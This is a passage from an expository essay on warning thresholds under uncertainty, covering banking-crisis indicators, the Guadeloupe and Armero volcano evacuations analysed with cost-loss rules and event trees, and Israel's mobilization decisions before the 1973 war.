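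Bank regulators now use the gap as a guide in setting the *countercyclical capital buffer*, extra capital that banks must build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. The buffer is part of the Basel III rules, which regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, it starts when the gap passes 2 percentage points and rises linearly to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points, so a gap of 6 points would suggest a buffer of 1.25%. National regulators can depart from this guidance. The buffer makes loans somewhat more expensive, which does much less harm than a banking crisis, so by the cost–loss rule regulators can accept far more false alarms for it than for a measure such as closing banks.

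The gap can mislead because its trend follows the data. After a very long boom, the trend catches up with the credit ratio, and the gap shrinks while debts remain high. After a crash, the trend can stay above the ratio for years and hide the start of a new boom. Partly for these reasons, economists also look at other measures. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann found that household debt and cross-border debt were about as informative as the usual credit measures in recent data.

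### Performance on new crises

Researchers usually test such a system *out of sample*, by estimating it on one period and applying it to a later one. In the Asian crisis, the signals approach did slightly better than guessing. Berg and Pattillo found that a crisis followed 37% of the alarms at the 25% level, compared with 24% of the months without an alarm. Two rival models from before 1997 gave no useful forecasts. In Edison's version, six indicators were signalling for Thailand in May and June 1997, just before it devalued the baht, but almost none were for Indonesia, which suffered one of the worst collapses. The countries with the highest crisis probabilities at the end of 1996 were Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil and Colombia.

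Results for 2008 look better. *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2009), from the Bank for International Settlements, reported that indicators based on credit and asset prices were "fairly successful" in signalling trouble in several banking systems, including the American one. This test is the most convincing, because the indicators came from the researchers' earlier work, with only property prices added. It also exposed a limit of domestic indicators, which can't detect the risk that a bank will lose heavily on foreign loans while credit at home grows slowly. Lo Duca and Peltonen (2010) combined domestic and global indicators and also reported good results for 2008–09. According to Beutel (2018), ordinary logit models estimated on earlier data would have predicted the crisis for many countries.

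These successes are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem. Economists who run a test after a crisis know what happened, which can influence the variables they include even if their estimates use only earlier data. The crises of 2008 were also closely linked, so successes in ten countries are not independent. Alessi and Detken's study, dated January 2009, shows how much could depend on the choice of indicator. Their worldwide credit gap gave persistent warnings in the booms of 2005–07, but the equivalent gap for M1, a narrow measure of money, gave none, even though it had been their best indicator for officials who dislike false alarms.

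Machine learning models have not clearly improved on logit models in predicting banking crises. Beutel concluded that they needed further improvement before they could add much. Ristolainen (2018) was more positive, reporting in *Predicting Banking Crises with Artificial Neural Networks* that a neural network trained on earlier crises predicted every crisis in the test set 24 months ahead. But a model that always warned would also predict every crisis, so this result means little without a low false-alarm rate. Flexible models also tend to need many examples, and there have been few banking crises.

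### Few crises, revised data and averted crises

A record with many pre-crisis months may contain only a few crises. With a 24-month window, the 100 pre-crisis months in the earlier example come from about four crises, and the gap between 20 and 60 hits could depend on how the indicator behaved before one or two of them. Even with ten crises, an indicator that signaled before eight of them could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

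With so few events, a search for the best threshold partly fits accidents of the sample, which is called *overfitting*. Alessi and Detken's results show a clear sign of it. Their worldwide credit gap was the same series for all 18 countries, yet its best threshold ranged from the 40th to the 85th percentile depending on the country. They had little more than one costly boom per country to learn from. Testing 89 indicators on 24 booms adds to the risk, because some will look good by luck. Alessi and Detken reduced this risk by using one percentile for all countries, but they still chose that percentile using data from the whole evaluation period.

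Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, propose setting the threshold from officials' preferences alone. If a model produces probabilities, officials can apply the cost–loss rule and decide to act above, say, 20%. In simulations and in reruns of two published models, thresholds set this way did better on new data, on average, than thresholds fitted to the past. They also stay the same when new data arrive. A fitted threshold moves, so a country can go on or off alert even though its economy hasn't changed. But the method requires accurate probabilities, and a model's output may not be accurate, as with the volcano model at Whakaari. The probabilities are also estimated from the same few crises, so the method removes only one source of overfitting.

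The data also change. About two years after Kaminsky and colleagues, Edison used the same International Monetary Fund statistics and found 70 crises instead of 72. She could not reproduce their ratios exactly, and she names revisions to the figures as one likely reason. The list of crises can also change as years are added, because the definition depends on a country's average and standard deviation, and one huge crisis can raise the cutoff so much that earlier ones no longer count. With data up to 1995, Malaysia had five crises. When Edison added the years to 1999, only the 1997 collapse still counted, and every signal before the other five became a false alarm. Testing a model on revised figures also gives it information that nobody had at the time.

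Reactions to a signal can also distort an indicator's record. Berg and Pattillo note that governments or creditors may respond to a signal and prevent the crisis, in which case a useful warning counts as a false alarm. Suppose that in the earlier example officials had averted the crises behind 20 of the loose threshold's 60 hits. The record would then contain 40 hits in 80 pre-crisis months and 200 false alarms in 920 quiet ones. The noise-to-signal ratio would rise from 0.33 to 0.43, and an economist might drop an indicator that had helped officials prevent crises. Conversely, if investors watch an indicator and sell when it crosses its threshold, the signal itself may help cause the crisis, and the indicator's record will look better than it should.

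## Deciding with little data: the volcanoes at Guadeloupe and Armero

A volcano may stay quiet for centuries, so officials deciding whether to evacuate its slopes have few past cases to go on. Two such decisions ended in opposite errors. In August 1976 the French authorities evacuated about 73,000 people from around La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, and no major eruption came. In November 1985 the Colombian authorities did not evacuate the town of Armero, below the volcano Nevado del Ruiz, and mudflows killed about 23,000 people, most of them in the town.

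### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière normally has about 15 recorded earthquakes a month. According to the timeline in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014), the number began to climb in July 1975 and reached 607 in March 1976. On 8 July 1976 a steam explosion split the summit and darkened the area for 20 minutes. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an evacuation order.

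Steam explosions come from overheated underground water and mainly threaten the area near the summit. The danger to the towns depended on whether magma was also rising, because the volcano could then produce a *pyroclastic flow*, a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash like the one that killed about 28,000 people on nearby Martinique in 1902. La Soufrière had had five steam eruptions since 1690, and none had turned into an eruption of magma, but five cases were too few to show that this one wouldn't. Even if the true chance had been 45% each time, a run of five without a magma eruption would still happen about one time in twenty. This eruption also followed a year of growing earthquakes, which the earlier ones had not.

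Two French volcanologists gave opposite advice. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Paris institute of earth physics, arrived in mid-July and concluded that no magma was involved and that clear signs would precede anything worse. He left for Ecuador on 26 July. Robert Brousse, who headed the government's scientific committee, was much more pessimistic. While Tazieff was away, John Tomblin, a seismologist based in Trinidad, also advised the prefect, who represented the French state on the island. On 10 August Tomblin estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption.

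Two days later, scientists reported that 40% of the ash was fresh volcanic glass, which would mean new magma was close to the surface. On 15 August Brousse, Tomblin and Michel Feuillard, the head of the local observatory, told officials that the process was irreversible and that people had to leave. The prefect ordered a full evacuation that morning. About 33,600 people had left over the previous three days, and another 40,000 left by nine in the evening. Some 2,000 refused. During a visit in May, the French president had asked for a zero-risk policy, which under the cost–loss rule means a threshold close to zero. On 16 August the prefect said the chance of nothing happening was 1 in 10,000.

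Tazieff came back at the end of August and contradicted Brousse. An explosion injured him at the summit on 30 August, but the next day he still said people could safely return to work during the day. On 19 September the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States reported no fresh glass in the July ash. Researchers later traced the supposedly new glass to deposits from an eruption in 1530. Tazieff attacked the institute's mistaken report, and in late October the institute removed him from his post. In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation but advised that people could now go home. The evacuation formally ended on 15 December.

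Nobody died at Guadeloupe in 1976, but Hincks and colleagues cite a cost of about 342 million US dollars at the time, or about 4,650 dollars per evacuee, not counting uninsured property and livestock. Some of the damage was permanent, as the evacuation reinforced the government's existing plan to move the banana port from Basse-Terre, the island's capital. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, report that many people still believe the authorities exaggerated the risk for political reasons.

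The public dispute was over whether glass in the ash came from fresh magma, but the decision also depended on how much warning there would be before a large explosion. Tazieff expected clear signs beforehand. Many other scientists feared that the worst explosion would come at or near the start, as on Martinique. Waiting would be fairly safe if Tazieff was right, because the last 40,000 people needed only about twelve hours to leave, but it could be fatal if he was wrong. The explosion of 8 July had come without warning, which was some reason to doubt him, although it was only a steam explosion.

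### Armero, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz has an ice cap, so even a small eruption can melt enough ice to send volcanic mudflows, or *lahars*, down its rivers. In 1845 a mudflow killed about 1,000 people where Armero later stood. Geologists therefore had a fairly good idea of what an eruption would do, but they didn't know when one would happen.

The American volcanologist Barry Voight reconstructed the year before the disaster in a chronicle, a Spanish version of which appeared in *Desastres y Sociedad* (1996). Climbers noticed tremors and unusual steam in November 1984. The only seismograph in the region broke down in February 1985. In March Tomblin, who by then worked for the United Nations disaster relief office, visited Ruiz and said its activity was typical of the period before a large eruption. He asked the Colombian agencies for a hazard map and an evacuation plan. Progress was slow until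 11 September, when a steam explosion sent a flow of rock and mud 27 kilometres down one of the rivers.

Geologists produced a preliminary map on 7 October. Government officials called it too alarmist, but the newspaper *El Espectador* printed a version on its front page two days later. A team of Italian volcanologists then advised that mudflows were likely in any type of eruption and that every town needed a fast alarm and a known place of refuge. The regional emergency committee scheduled a meeting with the mayors for 15 November to examine their towns' plans.

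Ruiz erupted two days before that meeting. An explosion at 15:06 on 13 November dropped ash on the region, and the committee, which was meeting in the provincial capital, told the police and the Red Cross to prepare for mudflows. By 19:30 the ash had stopped and the situation was reported as normal. Radio Armero and the parish priest urged people to stay calm. The main eruption began at 21:08. Officials in the capital tried to order an evacuation of Armero between 21:45 and 22:00, but there is no evidence that residents received an official order. The mudflow arrived at about 23:00 and killed more than 20,000 of the town's 29,000 people.

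Voight does not think that the poor equipment caused the disaster. An observer nine kilometres from the crater reported the eruption by radio soon enough to save many lives. *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) concludes that the government was unwilling to accept the economic and political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm, and calls the catastrophe "a calculated risk". According to his article in *Desastres y Sociedad*, officials feared that they would have to support the evacuees for an unknown length of time, that looters or guerrillas might move into the empty towns, and that many residents would refuse to go. Nobody wanted to take responsibility unless the eruption was certain. Requiring certainty puts the warning threshold at 100%, which a forecast almost never reaches, so the plan depended on detecting an eruption that had already started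 and clearing Armero in about two hours.

At Guadeloupe's cost per person, moving the people of Armero for a few months would have cost about 135 million dollars in 1976 money, though probably less in a poorer country. But Armero was only one of the towns in danger. Voight estimates that perhaps 80,000 people were still at risk along the rivers after the disaster, and officials in October could not have known which valley would suffer most.

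There is little evidence that the false alarm at Guadeloupe made the Colombians hesitate. Voight quotes a passage from a book by Decker and Decker in which critics accuse the volcanologists at Guadeloupe of crying wolf, but he uses it to illustrate a dilemma that any government faces. The reasons he gives for the Colombian officials' reluctance are about Colombia. Tomblin, the clearest personal link between the two crises, had joined the call for evacuation at Guadeloupe in 1976 and later pressed the Colombians to prepare. Guadeloupe may have made some scientists more cautious, but Voight's account doesn't show that it influenced the people who decided.

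Strong earthquakes began under Ruiz late on 3 January 1986, and the authorities evacuated about 15,000 people from the valleys. The alarm was false, and no dangerous mudflow came. But the evacuation began six hours and forty minutes after the earthquakes started, so a mudflow as fast as the one that hit Armero in November would have arrived long before then.

### Building a probability from judgment

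Neither government had a record it could use to estimate hit rates and false-alarm rates, and a machine-learning model like the one for Whakaari would have had almost no data to learn from. Experts can instead do as Tomblin did. He split the question into two smaller ones and multiplied his answers, 0.25 and 0.5, to estimate a 12.5% chance of a large eruption.

An *event tree* extends this method. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, use seven steps to find the chance that a pyroclastic flow will reach a given place in the next month:

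1. the volcano becomes restless;
2. magma is the cause;
3. the magma reaches the surface;
4. it comes out at a particular spot;
5. the eruption has a particular size;
6. an eruption of that size produces a pyroclastic flow;
7. the flow reaches the place in question.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives the probability of one path, and adding up the paths for every possible spot and size gives the total. The tree also helps to locate disagreements, such as the one between Tazieff and Brousse about step 2, which scientists could investigate by analysing more ash. But errors multiply too, so if all seven numbers were too high by a factor of 1.5, the result would be about 17 times too high.

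When no data exist for a step, the numbers come from *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting judgments. For their study of Guadeloupe, Hincks and colleagues brought together seven volcanologists, including themselves, for two days in November 2007. After a group discussion, each expert privately answered 62 questions, such as how likely the ground is to deform if magma has entered at depth. Each answer included a middle estimate, a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low. The researchers then combined the answers with equal weights. They judged the group too small and too varied to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

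The answers show how little the experts knew. Their combined estimate of how often new magma enters the system at depth ranged from once in about 3,300 years to three times a year. On one question about shallow earthquakes, four experts gave a high probability and the other three a much lower one, and the group did not resolve the disagreement. Combining such answers produces a middle value that may not match any expert's opinion.

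Hincks and colleagues put the experts' answers into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that links hidden conditions, such as rising magma, to things scientists can observe, such as earthquakes, gas and glass in the ash. Each link has a probability, including the probability of a misleading observation. When someone enters an observation, the network updates the chance of each hidden condition and of an eruption, much as a positive drug test updates the odds of drug use. The team ran the network 10,000 times with numbers drawn from the experts' ranges, entering what scientists had observed at each date.

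Until early July 1976, the estimated chance of a magma eruption within three months was almost certainly below 1%. It jumped to about 30% on 9 July, dipped slightly on 13 August and peaked at the end of August. For 31 August, the network gave an average probability of about 40% for a magma eruption or blast and 50% for no eruption. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the decision to evacuate was "rational and defensible" and that some scientists' very definite views at the time were hard to justify.

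The mistaken glass report contributed to the August peak, but the estimate had already reached 30% a month before anyone reported glass, so the case for evacuating did not depend entirely on the mistake. The figures are much less reliable. Hincks and colleagues say that some may be too high, and the experts could not forget what they had learned since 1976. The jump from under 1% to 30% within days is also odd, since earthquakes had been running at about 40 times the normal rate since March. Scientists can also produce such estimates during a crisis. Aspinall and Woo (2014), in *Santorini unrest 2011–2012*, describe a network they built quickly to help the British government plan for a possible eruption of the Greek island.

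### A threshold for evacuation

An estimate of 30% is useful only alongside a threshold. Marzocchi and Woo use a version of the cost–loss ratio for evacuations:

C/L = (R/V) / E

R is the cost of evacuation per person, V is the amount society will pay to save one life, and E is the share of evacuees who would die in an eruption if they stayed. The number of evacuees cancels out, so a village and a city can have the same threshold.

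To estimate V for Vesuvius, they used an Italian scheme that offered families 30,000 euros to move away, or about 8,600 euros per person. They put a resident's chance of dying in an eruption over the next 40 years at about 1%, so the offer implied a value of about 860,000 euros per life. They rounded this down to 800,000, about 25 times Italy's yearly GDP per person. If a three-month evacuation costs a quarter of a year's GDP per person, R/V is 0.01. In simulations, a pyroclastic flow covered 10% to 20% of the surrounding area, and they set E at 0.1. These values give a threshold of 10%. The inputs are rough. The 1% risk, for example, is based on three large eruptions in 2,000 years.

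Thresholds look much lower when the forecast is for one small place. At Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area near Naples, Marzocchi and Woo divide the map into one-kilometre squares and assume that a pyroclastic flow would kill everyone in a square it reached. E is then 1, and officials should evacuate a square when its chance of being hit passes 1%. For Auckland, New Zealand, *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* gives thresholds between about 0.3% and 2%, depending on how long the evacuation lasts and the value placed on a life.

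Applying the formula to Guadeloupe and Armero, with R in proportion to the length of the evacuation, gives:

| Evacuation | R/V | E | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesuvius, three months | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Guadeloupe, four to six months | 0.013–0.02 | 0.1 | 13–20% |
| Armero, one year | 0.04 | 0.7 | 6% |
| Armero, three months | 0.01 | 0.7 | 1.4% |
| Armero, one night | 0.0001 | 0.7 | 0.016% |

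For Guadeloupe, E, the share of evacuees an eruption would have killed, is a guess based on Vesuvius. With the actual cost of 4,650 dollars per evacuee and a V of roughly 300,000 dollars, to allow for inflation since 1976, the threshold is about 16%. The network's probability of 30% is well above that, and Tomblin's 12.5% is slightly below. But most of La Soufrière's known magma eruptions were small, and if such an eruption would have killed only 5% of the evacuees, the threshold would rise to about 31%. The evacuation was reasonable, but the decision was closer than it looks from the network's figures alone.

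The threshold for evacuating was much lower at Armero than at Guadeloupe because a mudflow would kill most of the town. Even if officials had moved all of the roughly 100,000 people in danger, about 23,000 of whom died, the threshold for a three-month evacuation would have been about 4%. After the explosion in September, with a debris flow already down one valley, a probability estimate below 4% is hard to defend. An evacuation in March would have been harder to justify, and a three-month one would have ended in June as a false alarm.

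With ash falling on the region on the evening of 13 November, a chance of about 1 in 6,000 would have justified sending people to higher ground until morning.

Marzocchi and Woo also give a rule for officials who are above the threshold but want to wait for the next scientific bulletin. They should evacuate at once if

increase in the share of people left behind > odds that the threat will fall × C/L

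If the threat is as likely to fall as to rise, and C/L is 10%, officials should evacuate immediately when waiting would trap more than an extra 10% of the population. A delay may be sensible where roads are good and the volcano gives days of notice, as Tazieff expected at La Soufrière. In Armero, a two-hour delay was enough to trap most of the town.

### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

A good decision can turn out badly because the people making it don't know what will happen. If the cost–loss rule sets the threshold for evacuating at a 10% chance of a major eruption, up to nine in ten evacuations can be expected to be false alarms. The absence of a major eruption at La Soufrière is therefore weak evidence that the evacuation was a mistake.

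The quiet outcome is still some evidence. If Tazieff had put the chance of a magma eruption at 1% and another scientist at 90%, the quiet outcome would have been about ten times as likely on Tazieff's view, which should count heavily against the other scientist. Against a scientist who said 30%, the same outcome favours Tazieff by a factor of only 1.4. It does not show that he was right to reject the evacuation, although he was right about the glass, which other scientists could check.

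The outcome discredits the prefect's statement that there was only 1 chance in 10,000 of nothing happening. His decision to evacuate was defensible, but the probability he gave to justify it was not, so the evacuation looked like a blunder when the volcano quietened down. If he had said that an eruption was less likely than not but too dangerous to ignore, the same outcome would have been easier to explain.

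The decision not to evacuate Armero would have been poor even if Ruiz had stayed quiet that November. Officials would have saved money, and probably nobody would have asked about the risk they had taken. Marzocchi and Woo recommend agreeing on the rules well before a crisis and recording the probabilities and costs behind each decision, so that an inquiry into a false alarm can examine the reasoning. Officials who decide not to evacuate should keep the same record, because inquiries seldom follow when a threatened town escapes harm.

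## Weighing mobilization against surprise: Israel in 1973

In 1973 Israel's leaders also had to weigh an expensive precaution against an uncertain disaster, but their danger came from enemies who could hide or change their plans. In the spring the government called up some reservists after reports of a coming attack, and no attack came. In the autumn it waited, and on 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked. Several writers see in these two decisions a *cry-wolf effect*, in which earlier false alarms weaken the response to later warnings.

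### A small army with large reserves

Israel had just over three million people and could not keep a large army permanently mobilized. Reservists made up about 80% of its ground forces and took at least 48 hours to mobilize (Bar-Joseph, 2009, *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*). Military doctrine therefore required the intelligence service to give 48 hours' notice of a war. Until the reservists arrived, a thin line of regular troops had to hold the front. The Suez Canal had separated the Israeli and Egyptian armies since Israel captured the Sinai desert in 1967. On the eve of the war, Israel had 18,000 soldiers and 291 tanks along the canal, according to Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. The Egyptian assault force had more than 100,000 soldiers and 1,020 tanks.

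A full call-up took men away from farms, factories and offices. The largest that Israeli leaders discussed in October, 100,000 to 120,000 men, would have taken about 3.5% of the population, equivalent to 12 million people in the United States today. If those men made up a tenth of the workforce, each week of their absence cost roughly 0.2% of a year's output, before counting pay and fuel. Israel could afford that for a week, but Egypt could leave its army beside the canal for months, far longer than Israel could keep its reservists there.

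Shortly before the war, the deputy chief of staff, Israel Tal, urged his superior, David Elazar, to call up reserves. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, Tal argued that a needless call-up would be a shame because it would waste money and spoil the holidays, but failing to make a necessary one would be a disaster. His reasoning follows the cost–loss rule and favours a call-up even when war is unlikely. It also favours one every time the evidence looks equally bad, and Israel had already had several scares.

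### The alert of spring 1973

In November 1972 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Prime Minister Golda Meir called a meeting. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes it from the minutes. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal at "close to zero". David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat sometimes did illogical things. Sadat then dropped the plan for the time being.

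The next reports pointed to an attack in May. Minutes quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* show Zeira telling Meir on 24 April that reliable sources expected Egypt and Syria to attack within a month. He thought an attack unlikely because Egypt had no chance of winning, and suggested that Egypt was exaggerating the threat to get the world's attention. Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, still prepared for war, in an alert called Blue-White, but the Egyptian army stood down. Gawrych writes that the government had called up some reservists at Elazar's request "at great cost to the treasury", but he gives no figure.

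QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) recounts that insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm. It emerged only after the war that Sadat had meant to attack in May but had postponed at the request of the Syrian president, Hafez Assad, whose army needed a few months to absorb new Soviet tanks and missiles. On this account, the sources who warned of a May attack were right when they gave the warning.

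Postponed attacks have discredited good sources before. Hitler repeatedly put off his invasion of Western Europe in the first months of the Second World War, often at the last minute. Grabo explains in *Warning Intelligence* that several warnings were therefore correct when issued but looked false a few days later. Some of them came from the deputy head of German military intelligence, through the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. When the invasion came on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces.

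The historian Yoav Gelber rejects much of the usual story about 1973 in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013). Using minutes from the time, he argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring and that the reservists came for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. He also uses Egyptian memoirs to dispute that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. In his view, Israel's leaders were worried because Libyan and Iraqi warplanes had arrived in Egypt in April, removing their main reason for thinking Egypt would not fight. The government then told the army to be ready for war by the end of the summer.

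If Gelber is right, the call-up was hardly a false alarm, and most of its cost was for a parade. He relies on documents from the time, while much of the rival version comes from people who later had to defend their conduct. But the minutes of 24 April confirm that warnings of a May war reached Meir, and Zeira's reputation could have risen as long as his colleagues believed he had been right.

### September and October

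On 13 September Israeli pilots shot down twelve Syrian fighters and lost one plane. Israeli leaders expected Syria to retaliate, so when nearly the whole Syrian army moved into positions from which it could attack, they could explain the move without concluding that war was coming. Egypt announced a routine exercise beside the canal and used it to bring its own army forward. On 4 October it said it was sending 20,000 troops home.

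Israel received eleven warnings of war from foreign intelligence sources in September alone, according to the QOSHE article. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly to tell Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Late on 4 October the Israelis learned that Soviet planes were evacuating the families of Soviet officials from Egypt and Syria. Gawrych reports that nobody at Elazar's conference the next morning could explain the evacuation. Zeira's confidence wavered, but he soon returned to his view that Egypt would not fight a major war without a stronger air force. He told the General Staff on 5 October that the chances of an imminent war were "lower than low", according to The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe*.

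Elazar took precautions anyway. He cancelled all leave, put the armed forces on their highest alert, sent the rest of an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights on the Syrian front, and had another brigade's soldiers flown to Sinai. By noon on 6 October the Golan had 177 tanks, and Gawrych credits these reinforcements with saving it from capture. But Elazar did not call up the reserves. He expected at least a day or two of warning, and the next day was Yom Kippur, the most solemn day of the Jewish year. Harkabi writes in *Interlude* that some people also feared a total mobilization would lead to escalation.

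That night Ashraf Marwan, a close adviser to Sadat who was spying for Israel, told the head of the Mossad in London that the attack would begin the next day. The news reached Meir, Dayan and Elazar between about 4:00 and 4:30 a.m., some nine and a half hours before the war began. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Marwan put the probability at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind. He expected the attack in the early evening, but it came at about 2 p.m.

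Even after Marwan's warning, the leaders disagreed about how many reservists to call up. Elazar wanted to mobilize the whole air force and four armoured divisions, or 100,000 to 120,000 men. Dayan wanted two divisions, or 70,000 men, which he considered the minimum for defending both fronts. Meir sided with Elazar, reasoning that if war came, Israel should be in the best possible position. Their meeting ended at 09:20, about halfway between Marwan's warning and the attack, and the first reservists were just reaching their bases when the attack began.

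At a 99% probability of war, the harm from a needless call-up should hardly have mattered, but Dayan may have been worried about politics. Kalman and Di-Nur cite Bar-Joseph's claim that he feared political damage to himself and his party if they disturbed the whole country on Yom Kippur for nothing. An election was due at the end of the month.

In the first 30 hours of fighting, about 600 Israeli soldiers died and the army lost about 300 tanks and 34 aircraft. Bar-Joseph blames these losses mainly on the intelligence failure. An earlier call-up would not have prevented all of them. The army had hours of notice, but only three of the roughly 300 tanks in Sinai were in position when the attack began, because the commander there had ordered the final move for 4 p.m. Doran, in *The Hidden Calculation Behind the Yom Kippur War*, argues that Israel's leaders would have underestimated the attack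 even if they had known it was coming, and might have acted much the same.

To have the full 48 hours before the attack, Israel would have had to start mobilizing by early afternoon on 4 October, before anyone in Israel knew about the Soviet evacuation. A call-up on the morning of the 5th would have given about 30 hours. The actual call-up began at about nine on the morning of the 6th, and by the evening of the 7th, about 33 hours later, enough reservists had arrived to stop the advance on both fronts. Mobilizing one day earlier would therefore probably have put many of the necessary troops in place at about the time the attack began.

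### Did the spring alert cause the October surprise?

Part of Makovsky's (2023) explanation in *Miscalculations and Legacies* is that Israel had mobilized several times for attacks that never came. The spring alert could have affected the October decision through its cost or by changing whose judgment people trusted.

There is little evidence that the expense of the May alert influenced Elazar's decision not to call up the reserves on 5 October. Gawrych attributes that decision to the expected warning time and the holiday. He mentions the expense, but says the alert led senior commanders to question Military Intelligence less.

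There is better evidence for an effect on trust. The political scientist Richard Betts reports in a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that Elazar lost credibility after May, complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, and failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right. Betts got this account second-hand from another scholar, Michael Handel, four years after the war. The QOSHE article likewise reports that neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge Zeira after the spring.

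If these accounts are right, the man who had taken precautions lost influence and Zeira, who had dismissed the danger, gained it. In the story of the boy who cried wolf, by contrast, people stop believing the person who gives the warnings. Zeira gained more influence than his correct prediction justified. Suppose that the chance of war in May was 20%. An analyst who knew nothing and always predicted peace would have had an 80% chance of being right, and a perfect analyst a 100% chance. One correct prediction of peace therefore raises the odds that an analyst is perfect rather than ignorant by a factor of only 1.25. If Sadat really did postpone the attack, Zeira's reasoning was also wrong, even though his prediction was right.

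Other explanations for the intelligence failure don't involve the spring alert. Zeira's department believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases and missiles able to deter Israeli raids deep into Egypt, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Sadat had abandoned that condition in 1972 and planned to take a strip of desert about 10 kilometres wide, which his anti-aircraft missiles could protect from the west bank of the canal. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry into the war, blamed the failure largely on the department's belief, and Zeira had already relied on similar reasoning in April, before the alert could have affected anyone's judgment. American intelligence made the same mistake, although the United States had not borne the cost of any Israeli call-up. But its analysts relied on Israeli estimates, so their error isn't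 independent evidence. The National Security Archive quotes a State Department intelligence chief who complained that the Israelis had "brainwashed themselves" and then the Americans.

Mordechai Gazit, a senior aide to Meir, thought that this belief mattered less than trust in the regular army. Makovsky quotes him as saying that Dayan and Elazar should have called up some reserves in early October but were sure that the regular army could hold. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, written by Shmuel Even for an Israeli security institute, also finds that both men misjudged this risk. Dayan admitted during the war that he had rated the Arab armies too low and his own too high. Someone who expects the regular army to hold will think that a call-up averts only a small loss, so under the cost–loss rule they will demand much stronger evidence before ordering one.

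Israel also had secret listening devices outside Cairo, attached to buried telephone and cable lines. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal*, which summarizes later research by Bar-Joseph, officials had limited their use after one fell into Egyptian hands, and only Zeira could order them switched on. Intelligence officers begged him to do so, but he refused until the morning of the attack. Dayan and Elazar believed the devices were on and had picked up nothing.

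That mistake could have changed their estimate a great deal. Suppose working devices had a 90% chance of detecting preparations for an imminent war and never gave a false signal. With the devices on, a commander who put the probability of war at 20% and then heard nothing should have lowered it to about 2.4%. With the devices off, silence was not evidence, and the probability should have stayed at 20%.

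The spring alert was therefore probably a contributing cause at most. In December 1972, before the alert, Elazar had accepted Zeira's low estimate while insisting on precautions, and he did much the same on 5 October. The alert may explain why he did not push harder. The belief about air power explains why Zeira gave a low estimate, and faith in the regular army and the listening devices explains why his superiors thought they could accept it. Since all of these factors favored waiting, one war can't show how much each contributed.

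### Warning now or waiting

Blum and Paté-Cornell's Pearl Harbor study, *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, uses the American record from 1941, including summaries of Japanese naval radio traffic and the cables of late November. In the study, an analyst must decide whether to warn now or wait.

Elazar had the same problem on 5 October, and his choice depended on how likely he thought it was that an attack would come without enough notice. Suppose that an attack without reserves in place would cost 50 times as much as a needless call-up, and that a last warning would settle whether war was coming. Waiting is then cheaper on average only under these conditions:

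| Probability of war | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of an attack without enough notice is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 2% |

Israeli commanders believed they would almost certainly get a day or two of notice. If they were right, even a fairly high probability of war did not require an immediate call-up. Their confidence in the warning system therefore did as much harm as the low estimate of the probability of war.

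A running probability also shows how much a new report should change the estimate. Suppose Elazar had put the chance of war at 5%, and Moscow was ten times as likely to evacuate Soviet families before a war as at other times. The evacuation would have raised the chance to about 34%. Waiting would then have been sensible only if the risk of an attack without enough notice was below about 4%. These numbers are invented, but an officer who had to supply real ones could not have set the evacuation aside as unexplained.

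Zeira gave his estimates in words. Grabo, who worked for decades in American warning intelligence, cites studies showing that people take expressions such as "probably" and "might" to mean quite different likelihoods, even when they are colleagues who have long discussed the same evidence. If "low" meant 1%, a call-up would not have been worth its cost at a ratio of 50 to 1. If it meant 10%, the case for a call-up was strong. Meir could not tell which he meant, and in practice Zeira's choice of the word "low" settled the decision as well as describing the evidence.

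Grabo believes that if analysts had estimated even a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet. That is plausible, since moving ships is a small burden compared with losing them. But she was looking back at a target that Japan did attack. American analysts at the time had to consider several possible targets, and if each had a 10% chance of being attacked, commanders would have had to take precautions at all of them and accept that most would prove unnecessary.

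### Why some surprises are unavoidable

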